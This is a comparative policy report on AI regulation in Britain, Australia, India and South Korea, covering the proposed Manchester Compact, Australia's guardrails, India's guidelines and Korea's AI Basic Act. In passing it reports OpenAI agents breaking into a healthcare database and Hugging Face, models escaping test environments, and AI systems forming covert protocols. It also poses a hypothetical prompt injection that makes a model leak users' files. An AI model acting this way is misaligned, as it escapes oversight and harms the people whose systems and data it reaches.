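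### The Manchester Compact

Ten days after becoming prime minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham told senior MPs that agreement on international principles should come before further national legislation on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November.

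A letter from the AI Security Institute prompted the urgency. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the business committee's chair, includes the passage Burnham read out. The institute reported that companies were using AI to build their next models, and believed, with much uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

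The proposed compact has four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

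Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about its safety work. Giving experts access to the laboratories helps the public only if they can report the problems they find.

The guardrails cover several of the business committee's ten gaps, especially on incident reporting and outside checks. They cover enforcement in less detail. Under the guardrails, someone should be able to "step in" when AI goes wrong, but the announcement does not specify whether this would be the developer or a government, or mention a power to halt a release.

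An international agreement on a common rule would give developers less reason to delay products in Britain or move work elsewhere. But the G20 includes the United States and China, and neither has agreed to slow down. At the United Nations in September, President Trump promised to resist attempts to rein in AI. A few hours later, Burnham called for a single set of global principles (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). The compact might therefore end up being vague so that every member can sign it.

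Britain could also introduce some safeguards on its own. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require essential services such as energy and health to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for companies that do not comply. Ministers did not wait for the G20 to agree before proposing these rules. Requiring AI developers to report when a model escapes from a test environment would also be useful, even if no other country did the same. Burnham acknowledged that governments might need to start on safeguards before the 2027 summit, but gave no timetable for a bill.

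### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia began with more detailed advice than Britain. Its Voluntary AI Safety Standard, published on 5 September 2024, has ten guardrails, written mainly for organisations that deploy AI:

1. Assign responsibility for AI and plan how to comply with the law.
2. Identify and reduce risks.
3. Protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of data.
4. Test models and systems, and monitor them in use.
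5. Make sure people can control or intervene in a system.
6. Tell people when they are dealing with AI, its decisions or its output.
7. Let affected people challenge a decision.
8. Share information with other companies in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that outsiders can check.
10. Consult the people affected, with attention to safety, diversity and fairness.

For example, an insurer that followed the standard when using AI to estimate storm damage from customers' photographs would compare the estimates with those of human assessors, let an assessor overrule the software, and give customers a way to dispute a low offer. It would also ask the supplier what kinds of house appeared in the training data. If the supplier refused to answer, the insurer would have a good reason under the standard to choose another product, but the standard would not give it a right to the information.

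The government published a proposal for mandatory guardrails on the same day. Nine of the ten were the same as in the voluntary standard. The proposal replaced the tenth, on consultation, with a requirement that companies carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system met the other requirements. Companies that followed the voluntary standard would therefore have been well prepared for the law.

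The mandatory version would have applied to high-risk uses. The government proposed to identify these by principles, such as the severity of possible harm to people's health, safety or legal rights, rather than only by a fixed list. This would have allowed for new uses, but the insurer might not have known whether its software counted as high-risk. The proposal also covered general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. It would therefore have placed duties on the company that trained a model as well as on the insurer.

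The Australian government asked the public to choose between three legal routes: changing existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that other laws would refer to, or passing an AI act for the whole economy. It had not chosen one by the May 2025 election.

### From guardrails to existing law

After the election, Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic, the minister behind the proposal, as industry minister. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on mandatory guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. The commission thought AI-specific rules should be a last resort, for harms that existing or technology-neutral law could not deal with.

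In October 2025 Australia's National AI Centre, a government body that promotes AI use, published the Guidance for AI Adoption. It reduces the ten guardrails to six practices. The match below between guardrails and practices is approximate.

| Practice in the 2025 guidance | Closest guardrails from 2024 |
|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | 1 |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | 7, 10 |
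| Measure and manage risks | 2 |
| Share essential information | 6, 8, 9 |
| Test and monitor | 3, 4 |
| Maintain human control | 5 |

The guidance has a short version for organisations that are starting out and a longer one for specialists and developers. It comes with templates, such as one for a register of the AI systems a company uses. It replaces the ten guardrails of the 2024 standard with six practices, which a small business is more likely to finish reading, and keeps most of the advice. It no longer serves the standard's purpose of preparing companies for a law, because by the end of 2025 no such law was planned.

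Australia's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 left out the planned mandatory guardrails. It relied instead on existing, mostly technology-neutral laws, which regulators would apply and the government would amend where it found gaps. The plan also included an Australian AI Safety Institute, with just under A$30 million in funding and a planned start in early 2026. The institute is to test advanced models, track new risks and advise ministers and regulators, but it has no power to license models or fine developers.

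Some existing laws have become stricter in 2026. Since March, codes under Australia's online safety law have required AI companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children, with large fines for companies that don't comply. From 10 December, organisations covered by the Privacy Act have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. Australia introduced both legal duties without an AI act. However, this approach covers AI piecemeal, and neither duty applies to a model that helps someone plan a cyberattack.

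### The case for waiting and the case against

Both governments argued that AI was already subject to law and that new rules might discourage its use. British ministers have nonetheless kept promising or considering a law, but have said that good testing, and now international agreement, should come first. Australia's plan treats a general AI law as unnecessary unless regulators find gaps that they cannot fill in other ways. Australian companies therefore have a clearer idea of their legal position than British companies, which have spent more than two years expecting a bill whose contents keep changing.

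Waiting has some advantages. A British bill drafted in 2024 would probably have focused on testing models before public release and might have put less emphasis on what models do inside laboratories, which the business committee now lists among its main concerns. Australia's plan to look for gaps first could also keep a new law from repeating duties companies already have.

In Britain, two parliamentary committees and a coalition of campaigners want legislation, and the business committee's chair belongs to the governing party. In Australia, Husic argued after leaving the ministry that the country still needed an AI act, because dealing with problems law by law would always miss some. The Australian Human Rights Commission had also supported mandatory guardrails. Their argument became harder to dismiss in 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked a national healthcare database in Australia. Privacy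 and hacking laws can apply after such an attack, but Australia had no AI law that required the developer to show a regulator beforehand how it kept its agents under control.

### A model that no regulator supervises

A hypothetical case shows what existing regulators can and cannot address. An American company releases a general-purpose model with a serious flaw. A prompt injection can make the model send a user's files to a stranger. A bank and a doctor's surgery buy assistants built on the model.

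| Who has the problem | British regulator | Australian regulator | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | Financial Conduct Authority | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority | Make the bank control the risk or stop using the assistant |
| The surgery | Information Commissioner's Office | Office of the Australian Information Commissioner | Investigate a leak of patients' data and penalise poor security |
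| The developer, after release | None for AI models | None for AI models | Use general law, for example against misleading claims |
| The developer, before release | None for AI models | None for AI models | Very little, unless the developer breaks another law |

If a bank and a doctor's surgery use assistants built on the same flawed model, the bank's regulator might discover the flaw first and have the bank switch its assistant off. The surgery could go on using the model, because nobody has to pass the warning on. Neither the bank's regulator nor the surgery's has a clear power to order the developer to repair the model for everyone. A privacy regulator could have a case against the developer if the developer itself had mishandled personal data, but a design flaw does not necessarily breach data protection law.

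British regulators told the human rights committee that their powers over AI cover how people use and deploy it, and that they cannot refuse or approve a new AI product in advance, Computer Weekly reported. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, compared AI with medicines, which have their own regulator. The comparison works well for the surgery's assistant, which has a definite purpose, but less well for the underlying model. A medicines regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, and a general-purpose model has no such list of uses to test.

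The gap is wider before release. If the model escaped from a test and attacked another company, the police could investigate the hacking. But no bank or surgery would have bought the model yet, so their regulators would have no reason to look at it. The AI Security Institute might have tested an early version if the developer had provided one, and could have warned the developer, but the developer could still have gone ahead.

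Australia's abandoned guardrails would have narrowed this gap by requiring developers of general-purpose models to test them, keep records and share information with businesses that built on them. The guardrails might not have applied to experiments in California on a model not yet on sale in Australia.

A British law could go further by giving the institute a right to examine models, making incident reports compulsory and creating a power to delay a release in Britain. All three leading developers sell to British customers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The government therefore has more influence over them than Narayan's statement to MPs in July implies, which was that none of the three was in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". It has much less influence over the foreign developers of open-weight models. Because of those models, hospitals, banks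 and power networks would need the stronger defences that Narayan proposed as an alternative to a bill, even if a bill passed.

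## India's AI Governance Guidelines

India's IT ministry published voluntary AI guidelines on 5 November 2025, a month before Australia dropped its planned guardrails. The guidelines argued, much as Australia did, that existing laws could deal with many of AI's risks. Less than a year later, the minister in charge said India needed an AI law.

An eleven-member committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The committee revised a draft from January 2025 that had received more than 2,500 submissions. LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) describes the final version as significantly changed. Most of the members were officials or government advisers. The others included a law firm partner and the co-founder of a software think tank. None came from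 a consumer or human rights group.

### Seven sutras

The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank:

- **Trust is the foundation.** People will not adopt AI widely unless they trust the technology and the organisations behind it.
- **People first.** Humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible.
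- **Innovation over restraint.** Governance should encourage people to adopt AI.
- **Fairness and equity.** Developers should test for discrimination, including against marginalised communities.
- **Accountability.** A company's responsibility depends on its function, the risk of harm and the precautions expected of it.
- **Understandable by design.** Users and regulators should get clear explanations, where this is technically feasible.
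- **Safety, resilience and sustainability.** Systems should detect anomalies and give early warnings, and developers should favour small, efficient models.

The third sutra, the most distinctive, is that "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", all other things being equal. Suppose a rural clinic with no radiologist wants to use AI to look for tuberculosis in X-rays. If tests show that the tool finds most cases, the sutra supports using it, because otherwise nobody would read the X-rays. But if the developer tested it only on patients in city hospitals, other things may not be equal, and the clinic cannot rely on the sutra to decide. TC260's first framework also prioritised innovation without explaining when safety should outweigh it, but the Indian committee at least acknowledged that its preference was conditional.

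### Recommendations and the action plan

The recommendations cover infrastructure, training, regulation, risk mitigation, accountability and institutions. Those on infrastructure and training are mostly about helping India develop and use AI. By August 2025 the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, was offering researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 subsidised AI chips. The committee argued that such resources also help with safety, because developers need computing power and representative Indian data to test whether a system is fair.

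The committee advised companies to obey existing law, publish reports on the risks to people in India, and set up a way for people to complain about harm. It suggested offering official certification or access to regulatory sandboxes to reward companies that adopt voluntary safeguards. It also advised regulators to focus on "real and present" harm and to avoid requiring approvals or licences unless necessary.

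The committee recommended "techno-legal" measures, which build legal requirements into software to make violations difficult. Its example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a data-sharing system that keeps digital records of consent. A hospital could use a version of it to let developers train a model only on the records of patients who had agreed. The committee acknowledged that privacy technology can make a model less accurate, and that DEPA has little influence on how people use the finished model. The ministry launched a handbook on DEPA for AI training in October 2026 (Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026)).

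The action plan has three stages:

| Stage | Main steps |
|---|---|
| Short term | Set up the new institutions; write an Indian scheme for classifying risks; look for gaps in the law; work out who is liable for harm; prepare an incident database; publish a circular listing the rules that apply to AI |
| Medium term | Publish common standards; open the database; amend laws where necessary; try regulatory sandboxes in high-risk fields |
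| Long term | Keep reviewing the framework; adopt new laws for emerging risks; plan for future scenarios |

The plan gives no dates for the stages, so nobody can say whether the government is late with any of them.

### The case against a new law

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its assessment of the risks. Like Britain, India would rely on existing regulators to govern the uses of AI in their own fields. An annex lists laws that could apply to particular harms:

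| Harm | Laws the committee lists |
|---|---|
| AI-generated sexual video of a child | Information Technology (IT) Act, criminal code, child protection law |
| Impersonation with a deepfake | IT Act, criminal code |
| Training a model on personal data without consent | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, IT Act |
| Misleading advertisements for an AI service | Consumer Protection Act |
| Using copyrighted work in AI output without permission | Copyright Act |
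| Manipulating markets with trading algorithms | Securities and banking laws |
| Discrimination by a recruitment tool | Laws on disability, transgender people, wages, and offences against disadvantaged castes and tribes |

The argument is convincing for the first two harms, which are crimes whatever software the offender uses. It was weaker for personal data, because the data protection act, passed in 2023, was not yet in force. The government issued the necessary rules about a week after the guidelines, but gave companies until May 2027 to meet most of their duties.

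The recruitment example also has a gap, because each of the listed laws protects particular groups and none generally bans discrimination by private employers. For instance, these laws might not help an applicant whom a tool rejected because of religion.

### Where the committee found gaps

The committee called for an urgent review of existing laws. One of its examples is India's ban on tests to determine the sex of a foetus, which exists because some parents have aborted girls after learning the sex. AI that analyses medical scans could also reveal the sex, so the committee wanted the government to review the ban.

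#### Liability

The IT Act of 2000 divides online businesses into categories that fit AI poorly. An "intermediary" can be anything from a search engine to an internet café. Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for other people's unlawful content, provided they do not start the transmission, choose who receives it or change the content. A chatbot writes its own answers, so the committee thought this protection would probably not apply to many generative systems.

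The law is also unclear about how to divide responsibility between companies. For example, a start-up might build a telephone advice service for farmers on another company's model, and the service might recommend a dangerous dose of pesticide. The committee favoured "graded" liability, which would depend on each company's function, the foreseeable risk and the care it took. That seems fair, but the committee did not work out how the grading would apply in a case like this. The farmer would also still have to find out which company made the mistake.

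#### Copyright

Indian copyright law has an exception for private use and research, but it does not cover commercial use or research by organisations. Much AI training may therefore be unlawful without permission. The committee leaned towards an exception for text and data mining, with some protection for copyright holders, and left the details to a separate committee under the commerce ministry. In December 2025 the commerce ministry committee proposed a compulsory licence instead. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, but would have to pay royalties.

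#### Content authentication

The committee called deepfakes a "growing menace" that required immediate action. It discussed watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content, but warned that criminals can get around them and that tracing may threaten privacy. It recommended that experts develop standards and that the proposed governance group review the law.

### Binding rules on synthetic content

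In February 2026, without waiting for that review, the government amended the rules for online platforms under the IT Act. The changes took effect on 20 February and apply to realistic AI-generated or altered images, video and audio, with exceptions for routine editing such as colour correction.

A service that creates synthetic videos, such as one in which a famous doctor appears to recommend a herbal cure, must label them clearly and, where technically feasible, embed permanent information about their origin. China's labelling rules also combine visible and hidden labels. A large social network must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers with technical tools and label those that are. Platforms have three hours to remove unlawful content after a court or government order, down from 36. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its protection under Section 79.

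The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that a three-hour limit leaves little time for a person to review an order, so platforms would remove too much automatically. The objection is strongest for satire and political speech, where it can take time to decide whether a video is unlawful. A short limit is easier to justify for sexual deepfakes, which can spread widely within hours.

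The rules show that India can regulate AI quickly without an AI act. But they rely on a law about online platforms, which would be a poor basis for rules on testing models for dangerous abilities.

### Loss of control beside everyday harms

Ravindran and colleagues list six kinds of risk: malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. They add that children and women need special protection. Recommendation algorithms can harm children's development by putting engagement ahead of their well-being, and sexual deepfakes harm women most.

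The committee addressed loss of control in a separate passage. It recommended that people be able to review and override AI at critical decision points. It suggested circuit breakers and other automatic limits for systems too fast for human review, such as those used in algorithmic trading. It also warned, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that advanced systems might create "covert protocols" to communicate and coordinate with one another.

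The safeguards are mainly for organisations that use AI, especially in critical sectors. The committee did not recommend that developers test models for the ability to deceive people or escape control, nor did it specify when developers should withhold a model. India's approach also depends on "empirical evidence of harm". This suits deepfakes and biased lending, which victims can report, but works less well for a disaster that has not happened yet, because regulators told to prioritise real and present harm will have reason to deal with other problems first.

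On national security, the committee mentioned disinformation, cyberattacks on infrastructure, autonomous weapons and border security. It wanted the home ministry to join the proposed governance group and secret intelligence about threats to go into the incident database.

### The incident database

The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents to show what harm AI causes in India, and how. Regulators or other authorised bodies would keep local databases in a common format, and the national database would collect information from them. Companies could report their own failures confidentially and without the threat of penalties.

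Two banks might, for example, use the same supplier's software to assess loans. If the first bank reported that the software unfairly rejected widows, officials could warn the second. In the hypothetical British case of a bank and a surgery with the same flawed model, nobody had to pass on such a warning. But the Indian system would also depend on the first bank being willing to report the problem.

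Cybersecurity rules are stricter than the guidelines. Directions from 2022 require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents to India's computer emergency response team within six hours. A bank would be legally required to report an attack on its loan software, but the guidelines would not require it to report that the software was unfair.

The design has two problems. The committee suggests that law enforcement agencies help decide how to use incident reports, which could discourage companies from reporting their mistakes. The text also defines an incident in two ways. The main part uses the OECD definition, which requires the event to lead to harm, while the glossary includes malfunctions that could cause harm. An agent that escaped from a test but was stopped before it caused harm would count only under the glossary's definition. The broader definition is better for safety, because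 near misses can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt.

The action plan gives the incident database a longer timeline than the new institutions, with only preparation scheduled for the short term. The telecoms ministry's engineering centre has drafted a standard format for incidents in telecoms.

### The new institutions

By late 2026 India had all three bodies the committee had proposed. The ministry announced the governance group on 13 April 2026 and called it the AI Governance *and Economic* Group. The committee had suggested the government's principal scientific adviser as chair, but the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, its members include the scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, senior officials from several departments and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. The committee had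 also wanted regulators such as the central bank and the Data Protection Board to be members, but IAPP does not name any.

A minister can settle disagreements between departments more easily than an adviser can. But Vaishnaw is also responsible for promoting India's AI industry, and the group has taken on part of that work. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the group was expected to direct most funding to a few uses of AI in health, farming and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months.

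The ministry set up the Technology and Policy Expert Committee the same month to advise the group. The committee's members come from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

The AI Safety Institute is older than the guidelines. It has a central hub that works with other organisations. The committee wanted it to test systems, draft standards and advise regulators, but it has no power to enforce rules. Although the institute already existed, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times in October 2026 was headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The disagreement may be about whether a network that coordinates research is enough. In Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), Mayank Vatsa,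 a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a related problem, the lack of Indian benchmarks for AI. Without them, an institute could test a model thoroughly in English and still miss failures in Indian languages.

India also hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in the series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park.

### The government changes its mind

The main objection to the guidelines, as to other voluntary guidance, is that companies can ignore them. In December 2025 the government told parliament that existing laws and regulators were sufficient and that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. It also said the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. This overstates what voluntary guidelines can do, because only a law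 can give regulators the power to restrict such systems.

In June 2026, the technology industry association Nasscom and a project of the UN human rights office called for AI governance in general to move from principles to implementation (IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026)).

The government's position was already changing in April, when officials told Aryan that they expected the new governance group to push for a unified legal framework covering every company that offers AI in India. That was three months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the incident cannot be the only reason for the change. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes, and called for a combination of technology and law, with industry taking the main responsibility (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations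 next month* (2026)). On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, but did not explain what had changed, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The action plan listed new AI laws as a long-term step, so the minister had reached its last stage within a year. The consultation has been slower. By 6 December its paper was about a month late, which the ministry attributed to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)). Those developments would be a good reason to change the paper's questions but a weak reason for a long delay, because the models will keep changing and a consultation paper is much easier to revise than a law.

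## South Korea's AI Basic Act and how a statute differs from guidance

South Korea already has the kind of law India's IT minister promised in October 2026. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, after merging nineteen bills, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers the whole economy and, unlike Japan's AI Promotion Act, includes fines for companies.

Most of the Act supports the AI industry, with articles on training data, start-ups, data centres and skilled staff. Companies' main duties are in Articles 31 to 36. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces this mixture to politics. Officials at the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, have hinted that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI and needed the regulatory articles to win over campaign groups and progressive lawmakers. The campaigners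 also wanted bans on some uses of AI, as in the EU, but the Act contains none. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is a well-informed critic but not a neutral one, having advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU and later helped to shape the official plan for amending the Act.

### Whom the Act binds

The Act applies to "AI business operators", which are organisations that develop and provide AI or use a developer's AI to provide a product or service. It also covers systems outside the country if they affect Korean users or markets, according to the law firm Cooley's guide, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). The Act does not cover defence or national security.

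A foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three thresholds:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year
- revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year
- an average of one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year

According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order. The rule gives officials a contact in the country. Britain and Australia do not require foreign AI developers to provide one.

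It is less clear which Korean businesses count as operators. Suppose one firm develops software that screens job applications, a start-up resells it, and a retailer uses it to choose staff. The ministry's guidelines treat the developer and the start-up as operators, and the retailer as a "user" whom the other two have to protect. The ministry chose this interpretation to avoid burdening every business that uses AI. Park thinks the Act's wording on operators fits the retailer better than the start-up, and points out that courts do not have to follow the guidelines. The retailer therefore can't be sure a judge would agree with the ministry.

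### Duties for high-impact AI

The Act defines high-impact AI as a system that can significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and is used in a field the Act lists. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives ten fields: energy, drinking water, health services, medical devices, nuclear safety, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions about individuals such as hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree.

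Operators must check before launch whether a product is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm the answer. If it is, they must:

- run a risk management plan
- prepare to explain the system's results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as this is technically feasible
- run a plan to protect users
- put people in charge of overseeing the system
- keep documents that prove all this

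The ministry's guidelines narrow the high-impact category considerably. Fully automated hiring counts as high-impact, but most software that leaves the decision to a person does not. The retailer could therefore stay outside the category by having a manager approve each choice, even if the manager approved everything without much thought.

According to Park, the ministry said in January 2026 that few existing uses qualified apart from highly automated self-driving cars. But the decree that fills in the Act's details exempts those cars from some or all of the five duties if they comply with the law for their sector. For now, this part of the Act is mainly preparation for future systems.

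Under the Act, operators must "endeavor" to assess a high-impact product's effect on people's fundamental rights, but they face no fine or order if they don't. Public bodies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment, so a company that sells to the state has a commercial reason to do one.

### Duties for generative AI

Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and must label what it produces. While a picture stays inside the app, a logo or notice on the screen is enough. If the user can download or share the picture, the company can use either a mark that people can see or one that only software can read. If it uses the software-readable mark, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the picture. Realistic fake images, video and sound need a mark that people can notice, though in a work of art the mark may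 go where it does not spoil the work.

China's labelling rules generally require both a visible and a hidden label. Korea's are more flexible, but *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reported complaints from companies that the extra notice makes the hidden mark hardly worth using. An amendment before a parliamentary committee would divide the labelling duty between companies that develop models and those that build services on them.

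Park raises the more fundamental objection that the Act binds the companies that provide AI tools but not the people who use them, who make most deepfakes. Anyone who wants to deceive others can also crop a visible mark out of a picture.

### The computing threshold

Article 32 sets safety duties for the largest AI systems. The decree puts the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs during training. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. The duties apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and carries risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, safety or basic rights.

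The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the ministry the results. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* notes that the ministry's draft notice on these duties set time limits for reports. The Korean law firm BKL adds that the notice defines "risk" to include only what is technically foreseeable. This is fair to developers, but it could leave out behaviour they did not expect. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, however, a developer would struggle to argue that an agent's escape from a test was unforeseeable.

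The Act may not cover models before release, because it defines a developer as somebody who develops *and provides* AI. A company that had not yet offered a model to anyone could argue that it had no duties for that model.

The ministry took the threshold from a US national security memorandum, Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025. Officials believed at the time that no model anywhere had reached it. But estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which Park cites, put two models already released by then above the threshold: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations and xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶. These estimates could be wrong because they come from outside the companies, and the ministry has a similar problem because it largely depends on developers to count their own operations. No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote in 2026, so the duties could have applied only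 to foreign companies.

### Fines and the grace period

The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation or suspend the activity. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is 0.003 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in 1 trillion won a year. Suspending a popular service would cost far more, so the power to give orders matters more to large companies than the fine does. But a company that ignores an order faces the same maximum fine.

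None of this has had much effect yet, because the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year. Until it ends, officials will generally not investigate or fine companies, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, corrective orders are also on hold.

The grace period is due to end in January 2027. According to the newspaper Electronic Times, the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government in December 2026 to extend it. The federation argued that fines would cause confusion while the detailed criteria remained unsettled, and smaller companies and start-ups said they were not ready. The federation's argument is reasonable for high-impact AI, where the criteria are unclear, but weaker for the duty to tell people that they are using generative AI, because most companies can meet that duty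 with a line of text.

### The first year

So far the ministry has applied the Act mainly by answering questions. Its help desk handled 552 consultations in about ten weeks, according to Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk*. Weekly consultations fell from 132 in the first week to 44 in the ninth, which the ministry took as a sign that companies understood the Act better. Companies may also have asked their most urgent questions first, or lost interest once they knew fines were a year away.

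By late September the desk had received 461 online enquiries. Of these, 212 were about notices and labels, and 117 were about whether a product was high-impact. A law professor at Hanyang University said that people can reasonably disagree about what a "significant" impact is, and wanted the criteria in binding law instead of ministry notices.

Critics disagree about whether the Act is too strict or too weak. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, objected that the definitions covered ordinary tools and that companies would have to report on their procedures instead of showing how well their systems performed. The ministry's later guidelines were narrow enough to answer much of the complaint about definitions, at least for high-impact AI. The complaint about procedures still applies, since a company can have all five high-impact measures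 in place and still sell a system that makes bad decisions. Korean campaign groups said in January 2026 that the Act ignored citizens' safety and human rights, and the narrow guidelines support their argument more than ITIF's.

### One threshold in law and another in guidance

China's 2024 framework also proposed a threshold above which companies would register their AI systems. It has a similar purpose to the threshold in South Korea's Act, but a company could act only on the South Korean one.

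| | South Korea's Act and decree | China's 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The developer of the system | Not specified |
| At what number | 10²⁶ operations in training, plus two further tests | A level of "computing and reasoning capacities", with no figure; also systems in specific industries |
| What they must do | Manage risks, respond to accidents and report to the ministry | Register the system and protect it from design through maintenance |
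| Who checks | The Ministry of Science and ICT | No agency named |
| What follows a breach | An order to correct or suspend, and a fine of up to 30 million won | Nothing in the framework |

A developer can check its training records against South Korea's numerical threshold and see clearly whether a model meets it. The two further tests are more open to dispute. For instance, a company could claim that a model was no longer state of the art a year after its release.

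This comparison covers only these two provisions. The framework's own proposal has no legal force, but China also has binding rules on generative AI. Under those rules, a Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public faces a stricter check than a Korean one does.

### What changes when guidance becomes law

#### Definitions

People can follow vague advice in good faith, but a company facing a fine needs to know exactly what the law covers. Korea's computing threshold is precise enough for this and "significant impact" is not, so passing a statute does not in itself make a definition precise. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a statute can create a duty and leave later rules to specify how it works. In Korea, even the computing threshold is in the decree rather than the Act.

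Precise numbers also become outdated. The Korean count already excludes the computing a trained model does to produce each answer, and some future hardware could fall outside the count altogether. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) discusses brain-inspired chips that calculate only when a signal arrives, so the number of operations is a poor measure of what the system can do. Qiao and colleagues define the most advanced AI by its capabilities and set no computing threshold. Their definition suits a research report better than a law, because developers would disagree about which models qualified.

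#### A named enforcer

Companies in Korea know which ministry can investigate them and where to send questions. They can also get an official answer on whether a product is high-impact, whereas NIST's framework leaves organisations to reach their own conclusions. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* discusses the difficulty of aligning the ministry's work with that of Korea's data protection authority. The ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation", and because it must also promote the AI industry, it may be slow to suspend a successful Korean product.

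#### People affected by a decision

A statute can give rights to people who have no contract with an AI company, but the Korean Act is weakest in this area. In the hiring example, the developer and the start-up have duties to the retailer, but the Act gives the rejected applicant almost nothing. Park finds that the only duty designed for people like the applicant is the rights assessment, which is optional in practice. Park compares AI with pollution, which harms people whether or not they bought the product.

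The ministry's guidelines recommend that companies consider people who are affected but are not users, so these people depend on guidance in Korea too. Some voluntary documents elsewhere recommend more protection for them but give them no right to it. Australia's 2024 standard recommended letting people challenge a decision, and Japan's guidelines call for a company to explain a rejection to an applicant who asks.

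#### Amendments

Korea's record gives mixed support to the usual argument for guidance, that legislatures are too slow. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists two amendments made before the Act took effect. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the Assembly passed the second on 30 December 2025. Parts of it applied from 22 January 2026, and the rest was delayed until 21 July to allow for a revised decree. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that the government approved the decree only a week before that deadline. Another amendment, on sharing training data from government projects, followed in October, according to the news agency Newspim.

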